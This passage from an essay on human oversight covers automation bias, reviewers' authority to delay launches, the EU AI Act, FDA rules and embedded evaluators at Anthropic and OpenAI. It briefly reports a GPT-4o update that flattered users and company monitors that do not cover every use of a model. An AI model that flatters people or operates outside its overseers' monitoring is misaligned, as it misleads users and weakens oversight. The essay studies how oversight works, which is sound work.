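An organisation can reduce this problem by having outsiders devise new seeded errors and by basing some on its own near misses. It can also keep a separate record of real problems reviewers report that resemble nothing in the seeded set. A low detection rate on seeded errors is good evidence that people are not checking properly, but a high rate shows only that they can find the kinds of error the organisation already knew to look for.

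The table shows which error each design addresses and how strong the evidence is.

| Design | Error it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the answer | Mainly commission errors | Moderate. Similar hurdles reduced them in an experiment with 199 people, but overall accuracy did not improve |
| Explanations | Commission errors, if a wrong answer is quick to refute | Moderate for mazes. Most other explanations did not help, and some made people accept more wrong answers |
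| Accuracy information and a traffic light | Commission errors that the other models do not share | Limited. One randomised trial with 72 doctors |
| Practice with failures | Omission or commission errors, depending on which failures people practise | Limited. The effect was large, but the experiment had only 24 students and tested them the same day |
| Accountability for accuracy | Both | Mixed. It helped students but not professional pilots |
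| Doing some work by hand | Omission errors from complacency, and possibly deskilling | Limited. The support comes from laboratory work, and the benefit in practice is uncertain |
| Caseload limits | Both, where people lack the time to check | Indirect. People monitor automation better when they have no other task |
| Seeded errors | Both, but only for the kinds of fault seeded | Strong as a measurement of those kinds, indirect as a way to keep people alert |

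## What authority do reviewers need, and what does the law require?

Reviewers can notice a fault and still lack the authority to get it fixed. Controllers at Reagan National knew which helicopter route to move, and a Boeing employee doing delegated certification work on the 737 MAX noticed two weaknesses in the aircraft, but they could not make anyone act.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. They also distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system. A radiologist can protect one patient by rejecting a program's wrong mark, but hospitals usually leave the decision to withdraw the program, which would protect later patients from its errors, to someone else. The radiologist therefore needs a way to reach that person and get an answer.

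Reviewers also need to examine the system itself. Until recently, outside testers of AI models often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face. That problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also come from a company's procedures. For example, its monitors may not cover every place where it uses a model.

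A company's written account is a poor substitute for access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but most readers could not check it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Evaluators who have only enough time for the planned tests cannot investigate unexpected results.

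Reviewers need to be competent in the particular decision they are making, since a radiologist who reads images well may not know how to judge a supplier's test data. They also need independence, so the person responsible for the launch date should not set their pay, deadlines or next job. At Thiokol, Bob Lund was both an engineer and a vice-president, so a senior executive could tell him to think as a manager instead of an engineer. But independence doesn't help if reviewers fail to examine the evidence. The Nimrod's independent adviser supported a safety case without reading the reports.

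Reviewers need the power to stop a launch over a reasoned concern, even if they can't quantify it. A concern is reasoned if the reviewer explains what they observed, what harm could follow and why the existing tests might miss it. Boisjoly's warning about the Challenger O-rings would have met this standard.

### A sign-off that a good score cannot settle

A company could give reviewers this power with a procedure like the following:

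1. Reviewers use the system before they see its scores, and write down any concerns.
2. An objection holds the launch for up to five working days. A reviewer who can say only that something feels wrong gets part of that time to work out why.
3. Somebody outside the launch team answers in writing. The answer can describe a fix, report a new test or give reasons for accepting the risk. It can cite a good score only if it explains how that test would have registered the problem.
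4. If the reviewer is not satisfied, a named executive who does not run the product decides and signs.

One reviewer can therefore delay a launch but cannot cancel it. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's managers could not have answered the testers' objections by citing the evaluations, because no evaluation measured sycophancy. A record of objections and answers would also let outsiders check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches over qualitative evidence.

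A written recommendation is not enough, however. After Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation on Challenger, NASA asked for the new one in writing. In the document he signed, Joe Kilminster, one of the four managers, conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and would take longer to seal. He then cited the rings' tolerance of damage and asserted that the second ring would seal if the first did not. The engineers did not have to agree, even though Boisjoly had warned that evening that the second ring might fail too. The fourth step would have sent that disagreement to somebody who had not already taken a side.

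Some organisations have procedures for handling dissent. Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel examines and a senior manager must answer. NASA has a formal process for taking a dissent up the chain of command.

The procedure causes delays, mostly to sound launches. Suppose 4 of a company's next 100 launches have a serious fault that the tests miss. Reviewers object to 3 of the 4, but also to 24 of the 96 sound ones, so only one objection in nine is right. If every objection takes the full five days to investigate, the delays total 135 days. If the investigations find the fault in two of the three faulty launches, that is 67.5 days of delay per fault found. A one-day initial check that dismissed 20 of the false alarms, and none of the correct objections, would cut the total to 55 days, or 27.5 per fault found.

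That is worth accepting to prevent an air crash. It may not be worth accepting for a fault that a company can undo within a few days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the procedure suits launches whose failures would be severe or irreversible. Delay can also do harm if the new version fixes something dangerous. Staff should therefore be able to withdraw a product or restore an earlier version without waiting for a sign-off.

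False alarms also wear people down. A manager who has answered 24 unfounded objections may answer the next without thinking, and reviewers who expect that will stop objecting. The company could check for this by deliberately putting an error in a trial version and seeing whether anyone objects and whether the written answer addresses the error. However, the case for the whole procedure rests on accidents such as Challenger rather than on trials.

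### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these powers for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. They include programs that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
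- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must suspend a system if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This standard doesn't require proof, so if a radiologist had good grounds to distrust a program, the hospital probably could not insist on a measured failure rate before suspending it.

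None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The provision on automation bias requires only that people can remain aware of the bias. This is a weakness, because Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still relied on it too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers, when the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. They add that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a warning appeared on a screen, but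 showing that automation bias caused a particular decision is much harder. Neither article of the Act limits how many cases a person may have to oversee.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. In Skitka's study, pairs caught no more errors than people working alone, but each pair worked through the flight together. Separate checks have a better chance of catching errors, as long as neither person leaves the work to the other.

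The launch of the GPT-4o update would have fallen outside Article 14, because a general-purpose chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system. The Act has other rules for general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues observe that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

### The FDA's guidance

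American law uses human review to decide whether some medical software needs regulating at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
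- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The program that marks tumours on X-rays fails the first condition, so it counts as a device no matter how carefully radiologists check its output. A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's written record might be exempt.

The FDA interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance. In the 2022 version, it took a strict view of software that gives one specific answer instead of several options, partly because of automation bias. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

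In Europe, human oversight of high-risk systems will supplement other safeguards, including testing and risk management. Under the American exemption, a doctor's ability to check the software replaces the regulator's review. If doctors don't check it, possibly nobody will. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had the means to check. The exemption does get useful software to doctors sooner, and the FDA could hardly examine every program that reminds a doctor of a guideline. But it assumes that doctors who can check the software will do so, and this is the assumption about human behaviour that the experiments support least.

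### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research shows they mostly cannot do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The rules then make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can buy a doubtful program for assessing benefit claims, have an official approve each result, and cite the official whenever somebody complains, without anyone having to show that the program works or that the official catches its mistakes.

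European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a token reviewer who signs everything, because this can take the decision outside the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if a person makes the final decision.

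In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Three Mile Island is one of Elish's examples.

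A prosecution in Arizona partly fits this account. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention, but also faulted Uber for weak supervision of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator deserved some blame for not watching the road, but Uber had created a job in which people predictably stop watching.

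In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux accepts much of this evidence but would repair oversight instead of giving up on it. Democracies assume that officials will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, so they limit officials' terms, make them justify their decisions, have groups decide together and let courts review the result. Laux makes the same assumption about the people who oversee AI and proposes applying the same principles to them.

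Green would not abolish oversight either. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the case. Both authors therefore want institutions to take responsibility for the reviewer's limitations. They differ mainly over the default, since Green would keep a system out of use until the agency had produced the evidence. Agencies can obtain such evidence in some cases. The MASAI trial showed that radiologists and a program could work well together, and an agency could measure its officials' detection rate with seeded errors. But no agency could fully meet Green's standard for faults that nobody has anticipated.

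Elish's objection also applies to the sign-off procedure. If the reviewer's signature is the only one on file, the reviewer will take the blame for a launch that someone else wanted. If the file also includes a written answer and an executive's signature, the blame is more likely to fall on the person who had the power to delay the launch.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outsiders deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions.

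Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed with the evaluators about what the evaluators could publish. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

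Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
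| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from one large training run, with test and monitoring records | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A few models and their written reasoning, and selected alignment evaluations | A report on released models only, after redactions |
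| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The announced terms cover access and publication, and do not give any of these evaluators the power to block a launch. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to stop an activity, while METR can only report its findings to Anthropic and the public.

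METR's position at Anthropic is still the strongest of the five. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

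At OpenAI, the evaluators have narrower tasks. OpenAI wants them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a reviewer with an agreed list of materials is less likely to find something unexpected. Mowshowitz notes that METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but that its first assessment covers a single training run. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

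Access to employees is also limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee with doubts like those of the GPT-4o testers might well keep quiet under these rules.

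OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said Sam Altman had overpromised when he offered "employee-like access" and that the company was quietly abandoning the promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

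Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although many of the known incidents with AI agents involved such models. It will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch over safety concerns.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment for about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI says it will then provide information on how evaluation results affect its decisions to release models.
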